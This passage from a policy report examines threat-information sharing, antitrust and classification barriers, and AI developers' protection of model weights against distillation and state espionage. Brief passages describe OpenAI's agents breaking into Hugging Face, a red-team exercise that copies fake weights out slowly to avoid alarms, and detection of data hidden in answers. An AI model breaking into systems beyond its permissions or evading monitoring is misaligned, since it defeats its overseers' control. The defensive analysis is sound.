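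Finally, suppose the NSA knows from an intercepted message which firm is renting the accounts. It can't forward the message, because most of the developer's staff lack security clearance and the firm might realise that someone is listening. An official has to write a version that leaves out the source, and someone else has to approve it.

The operators keep collecting answers while companies and governments complete legal review and approval. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. At that rate, ten days of legal review would give the operators another 6.4 million answers, and a two-month approval process would outlast the campaign.

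### Where companies can send a warning

The main channel between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for sharing three categories of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, with details of who may be responsible and how they operate;
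- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking, or to act without human control.

The imaginary team's warning would fall under threats. About a year later, the forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. It gave no figures or examples of attacks that a warning had stopped, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works against spies. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the forum and to build more channels to governments. In the summer of 2026, neither Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, nor any start-up was a member.

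On 6 April 2026, three members of the forum (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet) announced that they would use it to share information about industrial espionage linked to China, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). They planned to detect such efforts together and report them publicly. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, Bloomberg reported that month that the three companies had already begun exchanging signs of adversarial distillation but were unsure how much the law let them share.

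The plan seems to have moved slowly. Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, later testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that they had not discussed how to counter it. In the imaginary case, the competitors could compare suspicious payment cards, but each would have to decide separately what to do about the accounts.

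In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how companies can report attacks on AI systems to the government, but does not require them to. The agency wrote it after two exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to such an attack. It contains checklists of what to report, such as which model the attackers targeted and what technical traces they left, and explains what CISA will do with a report. Companies can limit how widely recipients share the information by using standard colour labels, which range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone.

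The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023 to share what it knows about foreign hackers with companies that build and use AI. The centre has worked with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies to publish advice on running AI systems safely. It belongs to a part of the NSA that works mainly with defence contractors. There is no public record of how many warnings it gives to AI developers. The imaginary developer might do best to contact the centre about an attack by a foreign state, but would first want its lawyers to check how the 2015 Act applies.

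### The AI information-sharing centre

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, to bring many of these exchanges together. Banking, health care and other industries have had similar centres for years. When a member sends in a warning, the centre's analysts check it, remove the sender's name if asked and pass it to the other members. This lets a bank warn its competitors about a break-in without identifying itself.

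The AI centre does not appear to be operating. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, called its development an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on how to set it up was still circulating among the agencies. Its opening had not been publicly announced by early December.

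Andersen gave a reasonable excuse for the delay. CyberScoop reported that he wanted to avoid a government centre that ran parallel to industry's own efforts. But industry has not waited, and on 4 August more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft that deals mostly with misbehaving AI agents. Existing methods of reporting software flaws don't suit an agent that breaks into the wrong system, because there is nothing to patch. They don't suit a foreign spy's fraudulent accounts either, but those accounts are not SAFE's main concern.

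Even a working AI-ISAC might help AI developers less than its name suggests. Its main purpose is to warn critical industries, so it might alert a water company to new malicious software but tell a developer little about who is trying to steal its model weights.

Developers could get more help if the government designated AI as critical infrastructure. AI isn't one of the 16 sectors it currently recognises. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists benefits of designation, including help after an attack, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI designated, with CISA in the lead. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to be covered one day, but predicted that departments would fight over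 who was in charge.

CISA seems to be losing influence over how companies and the government share information about attacks. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the agency had no visible place in the president's new AI task force. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to get those operators to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. CISA had created councils in July for much the same conversations, as Edwards (2026) describes in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. Unlike the body they replaced, the new councils don't protect participants from liability, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure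 Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

### What came of the April memorandum

The White House made its most specific promises about sharing information in NSTM-4, the memorandum on distillation that Michael Kratsios sent to federal departments on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026) lists four promises: to share information with American AI companies about the distillers and their tactics, enable companies to coordinate their defences, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

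The joint advisory of 8 September partly fulfils the promises to share information and develop best practices. But NSA, CISA and FBI published it 138 days after the memorandum, and most of the conduct it describes was months old. Developers can use it to build better detectors, but it came too late to help anyone block the accounts used in the campaigns it describes. The agencies may also have sent private warnings, which would be more useful but which the public would not see.

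The government has made less visible progress on helping companies coordinate. Companies mainly wanted clearer antitrust guidance, and the Justice Department was still considering it in September.

The State Department reportedly told American diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* also describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill that would require officials to publish a list of attackers and allow the president to sanction them. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

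The same bill would set up a confidential channel for developers to report distillation to the Commerce Department. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that the bill doesn't expressly let Commerce pass these reports to other agencies. The imaginary team might then tell Commerce about its 2,000 accounts, but the NSA analyst who knows who rents them might never see the report. The bill also doesn't address the antitrust and privacy obstacles, which IAPS wants the government to investigate.

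### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shares its initials with the agency CISA but is a separate thing. Congress passed it because companies feared that warning others about an attack would get them sued. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) set out its main protections for a company that follows the rules:

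- Customers and others can't successfully sue it for monitoring its own systems for cybersecurity purposes or for sharing threat data.
- Sharing such data with another company doesn't violate federal antitrust law.
- Members of the public can't obtain what it shared through freedom-of-information requests.
- It keeps its legal privilege and trade-secret rights in the material.
- The Act overrides conflicting state laws.

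The Act also restricts how agencies may use the information. They can use it for cybersecurity and to combat certain serious crimes, including trade-secret theft.

These protections cover "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", terms that Congress wrote with hacking in mind. The address of a server that sends out malicious software is clearly covered. Information about distillation is a less clear case, because the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Someone who opens an account in his own name, pays for it and trains a competing model on the answers may have only violated those terms. The case for protection would be stronger if the distiller used stolen cards or hijacked accounts, and a business contract may not count as consumer terms. But American developers' clearest complaint against distillers is that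 they broke the terms of service, so a cautious lawyer might doubt that the protections apply.

The Act has also lapsed twice since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The first lapse lasted about six weeks, during a government shutdown. Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, then extended it to 30 September 2026. In September, Congress extended it again in a stopgap funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. The protection now runs until 11 December 2026.

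Most of Congress seems to want a longer renewal. The House version of the defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain the means to share threat data in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep the provision in the final bill. The Senate had not begun debating its version by then because Democrats blocked it in July over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has separately held up a long renewal over free speech concerns.

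Industry groups say another lapse in the Act would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, because companies rely on the Act's protection when they report to the clearinghouse. The 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, which gives some reason to doubt the more alarming predictions. However, companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protection within weeks, and the February renewal covered the gap retroactively. A company deciding whether to build a new sharing system for the next five years can't count on every lapse being short or covered retroactively.

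### Do companies need an antitrust exemption?

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, mainly agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits in each case. Sharing the technical signs of an attack would probably pass this test. An agreement among developers to delay their models could look like a limit on output, so courts might find it illegal without weighing its benefits.

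The government faced a similar problem with ordinary hacking. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Bill Baer, then head of the department's Antitrust Division, pointed to a 2000 letter in which the division told an electricity research institute that it would not challenge the institute's plan to exchange security information. But the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or states, so companies remained nervous. Twenty months later, Congress added the antitrust protection to the 2015 Act.

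The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. Many groups, including RAND, the Law Reform Institute and CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI security.

Officials have sounded less worried than the companies. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but also wanted to make sure companies didn't break the law by sharing information. His successor, Stanley Woodward, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department was reportedly considering new guidance, and quotes Jonathan Kanter,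 who ran the division under Biden, as saying antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a narrow waiver so that competitors could agree to slow AI development. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

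Much of this argument confuses sharing information about attacks with agreeing to limit competition. When one developer sends another a list of stolen payment cards, both become harder to rob and customers lose nothing. When developers agree to hold back new models, customers have less to choose from, and the companies may profit from the delay. ProMarket warns that a defensive coalition of AI companies could become a front for a cartel. That risk is a good reason to watch what the companies agree on, but not to leave them unsure whether they may share lists of stolen cards.

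A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. This might work for a permanent arrangement like the forum's, but the process often takes months, too long to help developers respond to a particular attack campaign. The letter also doesn't prevent states or private parties from suing. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exemptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a private lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology. Although that suit is about slowing development, it is unlikely to reassure lawyers who have to approve meetings between competitors.

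A bipartisan bill that two senators and two representatives introduced on 23 July would go further than guidance. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate against six kinds of AI risk. One is theft, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. To use this protection, a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such risks. The bill would also protect agreements to delay a model, provided the companies told the Justice Department first.

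Just Security's article on the bill argues that these conditions would make abuse very unlikely, though its authors helped develop the proposal. The theft provision may be hard to apply, because a developer looking at 2,000 anonymous accounts often can't tell which country is behind them. The provision on delays is likely to attract the most opposition. The two agencies could issue a short statement, without waiting for Congress, that developers may share the technical signs of distillation, but this would solve less of the problem.

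### How secret warnings reach people without clearances

Agencies have tried to get classified warnings to companies for more than a decade. A 2013 order by President Obama required some of them to share both classified and unclassified threat information with companies that hackers were targeting (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2014). The 2015 Act also requires agencies to set up procedures for sharing classified threat data with people who hold security clearances and for declassifying what they can.

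Governments usually share secret intelligence with companies through a "tearline". An analyst writes the full secret report at the top of a page and a less sensitive version below a line, so that officials can hand out only the lower part. For example, the top might describe an intercepted call in which a manager in Shenzhen ordered more accounts from a particular reseller. The AI developer would receive only the reseller's name, the network addresses it uses, and advice to check accounts that came through it.

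With so little context, the developer can't judge how good the evidence is. If the reseller also serves hundreds of honest businesses, blocking it could be an expensive mistake. The agency may decide to send nothing if only three people knew about the order, because sharing even the reseller's name could reveal to the manager that someone was listening.

Agencies can also give clearances to a few people at each company, or brief someone for a single day. The cleared person learns more but can't explain it to colleagues. After a secret briefing, a security chief who asks engineers to block a reseller may reveal part of the secret, even without saying why.

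The Department of Homeland Security gave classified signatures of malicious traffic to cleared telecommunications companies, which used them to filter their customers' connections. This helped protect the customers from ordinary hacking without showing them the signatures. It would work poorly against distillation, because the requests are encrypted on their way to the AI developer and look like any other customer's. The useful evidence is in the developer's own logs, so someone at the developer has to know what to look for.

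### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

The government has already run a large voluntary system for sharing threat data. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016, lets computers exchange signs of attacks, such as the address of a malicious server, without anyone writing a report. It is free to join, and the 2015 Act protects companies that use it.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators they shared had dropped by 93 per cent. The average participant therefore accounted for only about a sixth as many indicators in 2022 as in 2020. This average may not reflect the typical participant, because one major contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting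 and keeping contributors.

An earlier report, from 2020, suggests that companies lost interest partly because many indicators came without enough context to act on. A defender can't tell from a network address alone who used it, when, or whether the attacker has since stopped using it. Few participants contributed anything themselves, so the others had less reason to keep checking.

The 2015 Act was in force for the whole period, so legal protection was not enough to make companies share. An AI-ISAC could fail in the same way if it sends developers long lists of old addresses. A smaller group like the Frontier Model Forum is more likely to avoid this because its members run similar systems and can ask each other what a warning means.

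Sharing between people who know each other may also have a better record. Wiley Rein credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the hackers inside the United States, and the FBI praised their cooperation. However, the companies might have shared information without the Act, and Wiley Rein is a law firm whose clients benefit from it. The response also began after the hackers had entered the networks, whereas an AI developer can't recover its model weights if it discovers a break-in after they are stolen.

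### Cooperation between allied governments

Distillers and hackers often work through companies in other countries, so American agencies need foreign help to find the people who rent out false accounts or servers. In the Salt Typhoon case, investigators shared their findings with 80 other countries whose networks the group had also targeted.

The closest partners are the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2023 the heads of their domestic security services jointly warned technology companies in California about Chinese theft and launched five principles called "Secure Innovation". A year later the five governments published joint guidance advising start-ups to learn who might want their technology, put someone senior in charge of security, build protection into their products, and check investors, suppliers and foreign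 partners before giving them access.

The guidance is sensible for a company of 20 people that has never considered espionage, but a frontier developer with a large security team will learn little from it. It also doesn't include alerts about attacks under way. It may still help frontier developers indirectly, since they buy software and services from many small companies.

An intelligence agency that receives a secret from an ally normally needs the ally's permission to pass it on, which can also delay a warning. If British intelligence discovered who was behind the imaginary 2,000 accounts and told the NSA, the NSA would have to ask the British before telling the developer in California.

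In November 2026 the Financial Times reported a broader agreement between the United States and eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't name the partners or explain what the nine governments promised each other, so it is too early to say whether companies will get warnings under the agreement.

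## How well do AI companies protect themselves, and what help can the state give?

A warning about a foreign spy helps a company only if it can keep the spy out. The leading AI developers publish documents on how they manage the risks of their most capable models, including theft. None of the five companies compared here claims that it can stop a state's best hackers, and Anthropic says that it can't.

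### Which attackers do companies expect to stop?

Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers its security is meant to stop. In May 2025 it introduced a security standard called ASL-3, and in that year's policy it described the aim as protecting models well against non-state attackers. The standard is meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as state hackers who use the same broad methods against everyone. It does not cover state hackers who develop a new attack for one target.

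The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excludes every sophisticated insider and everyone a state has compromised. Anthropic counts as sophisticated anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, this could include a cloud company's technicians as well as Anthropic's own engineers.

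According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report listed ten protections for its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that machines run only approved software. Sophisticated insiders and states with chains of previously unknown software flaws remained out of scope, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could stop them. It also blacked out its caveats on six of the ten protections without saying which six.

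Theft of model weights would defeat some of Anthropic's other precautions. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs in the filters Anthropic runs around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

OpenAI lists its defences without naming the attackers they are meant to stop. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, the company says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, screens staff and contractors, and has outsiders test its security. Readers can't tell whether these measures, which might stop a gang, would also stop an intelligence service. In 2025, AI Lab Watch had asked the company in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* to say which attackers it planned to withstand.

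OpenAI tightens security as its models improve. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in hacking. It strengthened the encryption and protection of weights and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company confirmed the rating in September in *Path to Astra*.

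Google DeepMind used RAND's scale when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But it addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, and said its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

Meta, in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its Grok models, but it made no such claim about states.

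| Company | Attackers it says it can stop | What it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025–26) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, states using untargeted methods | Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders; states using new, targeted attacks |
| OpenAI (2026) | None named | Whether its listed measures would stop a state |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | None named; recommends SL2 to SL4 according to a model's abilities | Whether it will apply those levels if competitors don't |
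| Meta (2025) | None named | How much protection it considers commercially practicable |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state actors | States |

### Why Anthropic stopped promising SL4

Until February 2026, Anthropic planned to reach roughly SL4, the level meant to withstand most state operations, once its models became dangerous enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that version 3.0 of the company's policy turned this plan into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. The old promise had already allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar protection.

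Anthropic argued that if it alone paid for such security, it would fall behind and less careful companies would lead the field. Its post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also cited RAND's judgement that strong protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security agencies.

The first argument is partly right about theft. If two companies have equally good models and only one reaches SL4, a spy can steal the other's. But the argument doesn't excuse a company that is well ahead, because a spy can't get an equally good model anywhere else. Anthropic accepts this in principle, since it says it will adopt stronger protections if it has a clear lead.

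Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor that protects its models better at a similar cost. But OpenAI publishes too little about its security for Anthropic to know whether it needs to catch up, unless the two companies compare their defences privately.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect even against a company's own chief executive. A chief executive can order staff to grant him access, so the system has to block him unless other people independently approve, and he must not be able to fire them for refusing.

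### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best public evidence on how well AI companies have kept earlier promises. It scores the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in 2024, on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments.

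Two researchers independently scored every question, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

Three questions covered the promises about model weights on secure storage, an insider-threat programme and limited staff access. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored two out of three, and Amazon and Google each scored one. The other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Overall, companies scored lower on this commitment than on any of the other seven. xAI had not signed, so it was not scored.

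Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The averages differ because they give Palantir zero in the text but full marks in a table. The 17 per cent figure is consistent with their statement that no company earned full marks.

A company that scores zero may have weak security, or good security that it doesn't describe. It may also have few weights worth stealing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for companies that mostly don't develop models. Meta's zero is hard to interpret because Meta published the weights of its main models at the time, though it still had to protect them until release.

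The point Anthropic lost shows how much the scores depend on wording. Anthropic failed the question on limiting access, though in October 2024 it had published a plan to give staff only temporary access to weights, which would require a colleague's approval and a hardware key. The scorers may have refused to count a plan as evidence of practice. If so, the score was fair by their rules, but readers can learn little from it about who could reach the weights.

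Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because detailed descriptions of a company's security would help attackers. However, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the three weight-security requirements. A company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without revealing what triggers an alarm.

Companies also have less respectable reasons to keep quiet. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had told its staff, but not the public or the FBI, about the 2023 break-in to its internal messages. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Outsiders could not question that judgement for more than a year.

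By 2026, RAND had reportedly rated OpenAI and Anthropic's security at or just below SL3, which fits Anthropic's own account of the attackers it can't stop. But the rating is only weak evidence of how secure the companies are, because RAND made it from outside. A confidential inspection by qualified independent experts, with a published summary of the result, would give a better answer than more disclosure or guesses from outside.

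### Why is SL5 so hard for a company with millions of users?

A company that sells access to a model can't simply lock the weights away, because every machine that answers customers' questions needs them in its memory. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example just fits on a server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A company that serves customers with 80,000 such chips therefore runs about 10,000 complete copies, probably spread across several data centres, some of them owned by other companies. Each copy needs technicians, software updates and a connection that lets in questions from strangers.

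Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing lets a chip process data in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. New AI chips offer this. But in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) say that nobody has used confidential computing or tamper-resistant hardware modules on the scale that frontier models need. They recommend that the government help build and test large prototypes of both.

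The main published record of a company working toward this level of security is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) said it might one day be a target for "the world's best-resourced attackers". It proposed to find out what working on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, would be like. After early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

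By October, Anthropic had built a prototype and was running real tasks in it to measure how much it slowed the work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the later version that it had not added physical security of the same standard. The company planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon, and to complete most of a long list of ordinary security improvements by July 2027. It says it can't guarantee that its protections will work against future attackers.

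Anthropic also built a tool that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic so that software could detect any change. So far, software has detected one harmless glitch this way. Such checks could reveal that someone has swapped or altered a model, and might make it harder for a thief to hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers.

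OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much isolating research systems can disrupt an AI company's work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted internet connections from its research systems and redesigned them so that one compromised program couldn't reach other networks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, and some Astra work for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. The restrictions were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but many of them would also hinder a spy inside the network.

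One compromise would be to protect unreleased models first. Only a few employees use them, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that they are the more valuable target. A company could keep a new model in a few highly protected buildings while its staff tested it, then accept lower security when it released the model. This would give the company more time, perhaps months, but it would still have to decide when it could safely make those 10,000 copies.

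Spies may also have more reason to steal weights as companies block other ways of getting at a model. Anthropic warned in its August report that stricter identity checks and defences against distillation make theft more attractive by comparison. A developer that spends its security budget on catching fraudulent accounts could lead a state's hackers to target the weights instead.

### What standards and attack exercises could add

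The state can write technical standards that every developer can use. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's security levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security rules. They found no detailed standard for several of the measures that matter most to AI companies, such as monitoring how software uses the model weights, testing whether someone could smuggle the weights out, and checking investors for foreign influence.

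A standard would help even a company that already takes security seriously. If the company wanted to rent a data centre with limits on outgoing data, it could cite the standard in the contract instead of having to design the limit itself and persuade the owner to install it. The owner could then sell the same design to other developers.

NIST normally drafts standards slowly because it consults widely, while AI companies change their systems every few months. NIST has a pilot project to publish rough drafts sooner. Mitch and colleagues warn that this could establish a method as standard before anyone knows whether it is the best one, so companies might do better to treat the first versions as advice.

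With the companies' permission, agencies could also run red-team exercises, in which friendly hackers try to break into a network as an enemy would and then explain how they did it. AI companies already hire private firms for this, but government teams can imitate methods they know about from secret intelligence. They can also run longer tests. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

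In an exercise at an AI company, the company and the NSA might first agree on a target, such as a file of fake weights stored in the same way as the real ones, and on what the testers must not touch. The testers would then send a believable email to an engineer, take over his laptop and look for a machine with wider access. If they reached the file, they would try to copy it out slowly enough to avoid an alarm. Afterwards they would tell the company which steps worked and what to fix first.

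The company would learn whether its protections work together, which it can't learn from a list of controls. But it would be letting an intelligence agency into its network, and it might fear that the testers would see customers' data or that a bad result would lead to new regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens and learn to detect each step.

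Lack of staff may be the bigger obstacle. CISA offers red-team tests free to some private organisations, but it lost red-team staff in 2025, and military teams already have more requests than they can meet. A realistic programme could test only a few companies a year, so it would make sense to start with those whose models the NSA considers most dangerous.

### How would government vetting work?

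Companies cannot look up whether a job applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, but governments sometimes know. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways a government agency could help.

A few researchers could receive full security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most federal clearances, would investigate their backgrounds and then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism records as long as they held the clearance. Only citizens would be eligible, which would exclude many of the people who build frontier models.

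The agency could also do a partial check, for example of links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. This could cover foreign staff, but would need new legal authority. The company would receive the findings and decide what to do.

The simplest way to screen staff would be for a company to send a list of names to an agency, which would answer "pass" or "fail" for each. American chemical plants once had to check staff and visitors against a terrorism watchlist in much this way, and the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Port workers still undergo similar checks. A "fail" without an explanation protects the agency's sources, but neither the company nor the employee can tell whether the agency has confused the employee with someone else.

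A background check also covers only a person's past. Linwei Ding started at Google in 2019, and the evidence against him begins in 2022, so even a good check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. A check focused on people with Chinese connections would have missed Peter Williams, the Australian who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker.

Vetting only researchers would miss people whose access is less obvious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on its models. In April 2026, some contractors used a flaw in a data-collection system to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They did not get the models' weights, according to ai.rud.is, but the case shows why a company should, whoever its contractors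 are, limit what their systems can reach.

The people most affected by stricter vetting would include some of the industry's best researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. If vetting drove away many of those educated in China, American companies could lose more knowledge than spies would have stolen, and some of it would go to Chinese competitors.

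### What happened under the China Initiative

The United States has already tried a campaign against Chinese espionage that extended well into research. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to find and prosecute people who stole trade secrets or hacked for China, and ended it in February 2022.

Some of the cases were the kind the department had promised. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies. A court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Another jury convicted the chemist Xiaorong You of economic espionage for taking secret formulas for the coatings inside drink cans.

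Many others were about paperwork. Prosecutors charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from their universities and from American grant agencies, usually without alleging that they had passed on any secrets. These cases often collapsed:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was tried in 2021. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge then acquitted him.
- Prosecutors charged Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.
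- A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was an exception. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about his ties to a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences.

The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so MIT Technology Review made its own list in December 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft, while 23 concerned the honesty of researchers' disclosures. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Nearly 90 per cent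 of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

When Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme, he said he had found no sign that prejudice had influenced its decisions. But he accepted that grouping cases under the name of one country had made people think the department applied a lower standard to anyone with ties to China.

Fear was widespread among scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 of them in the programme's last months and found that 72 per cent didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, so these percentages may be too high.

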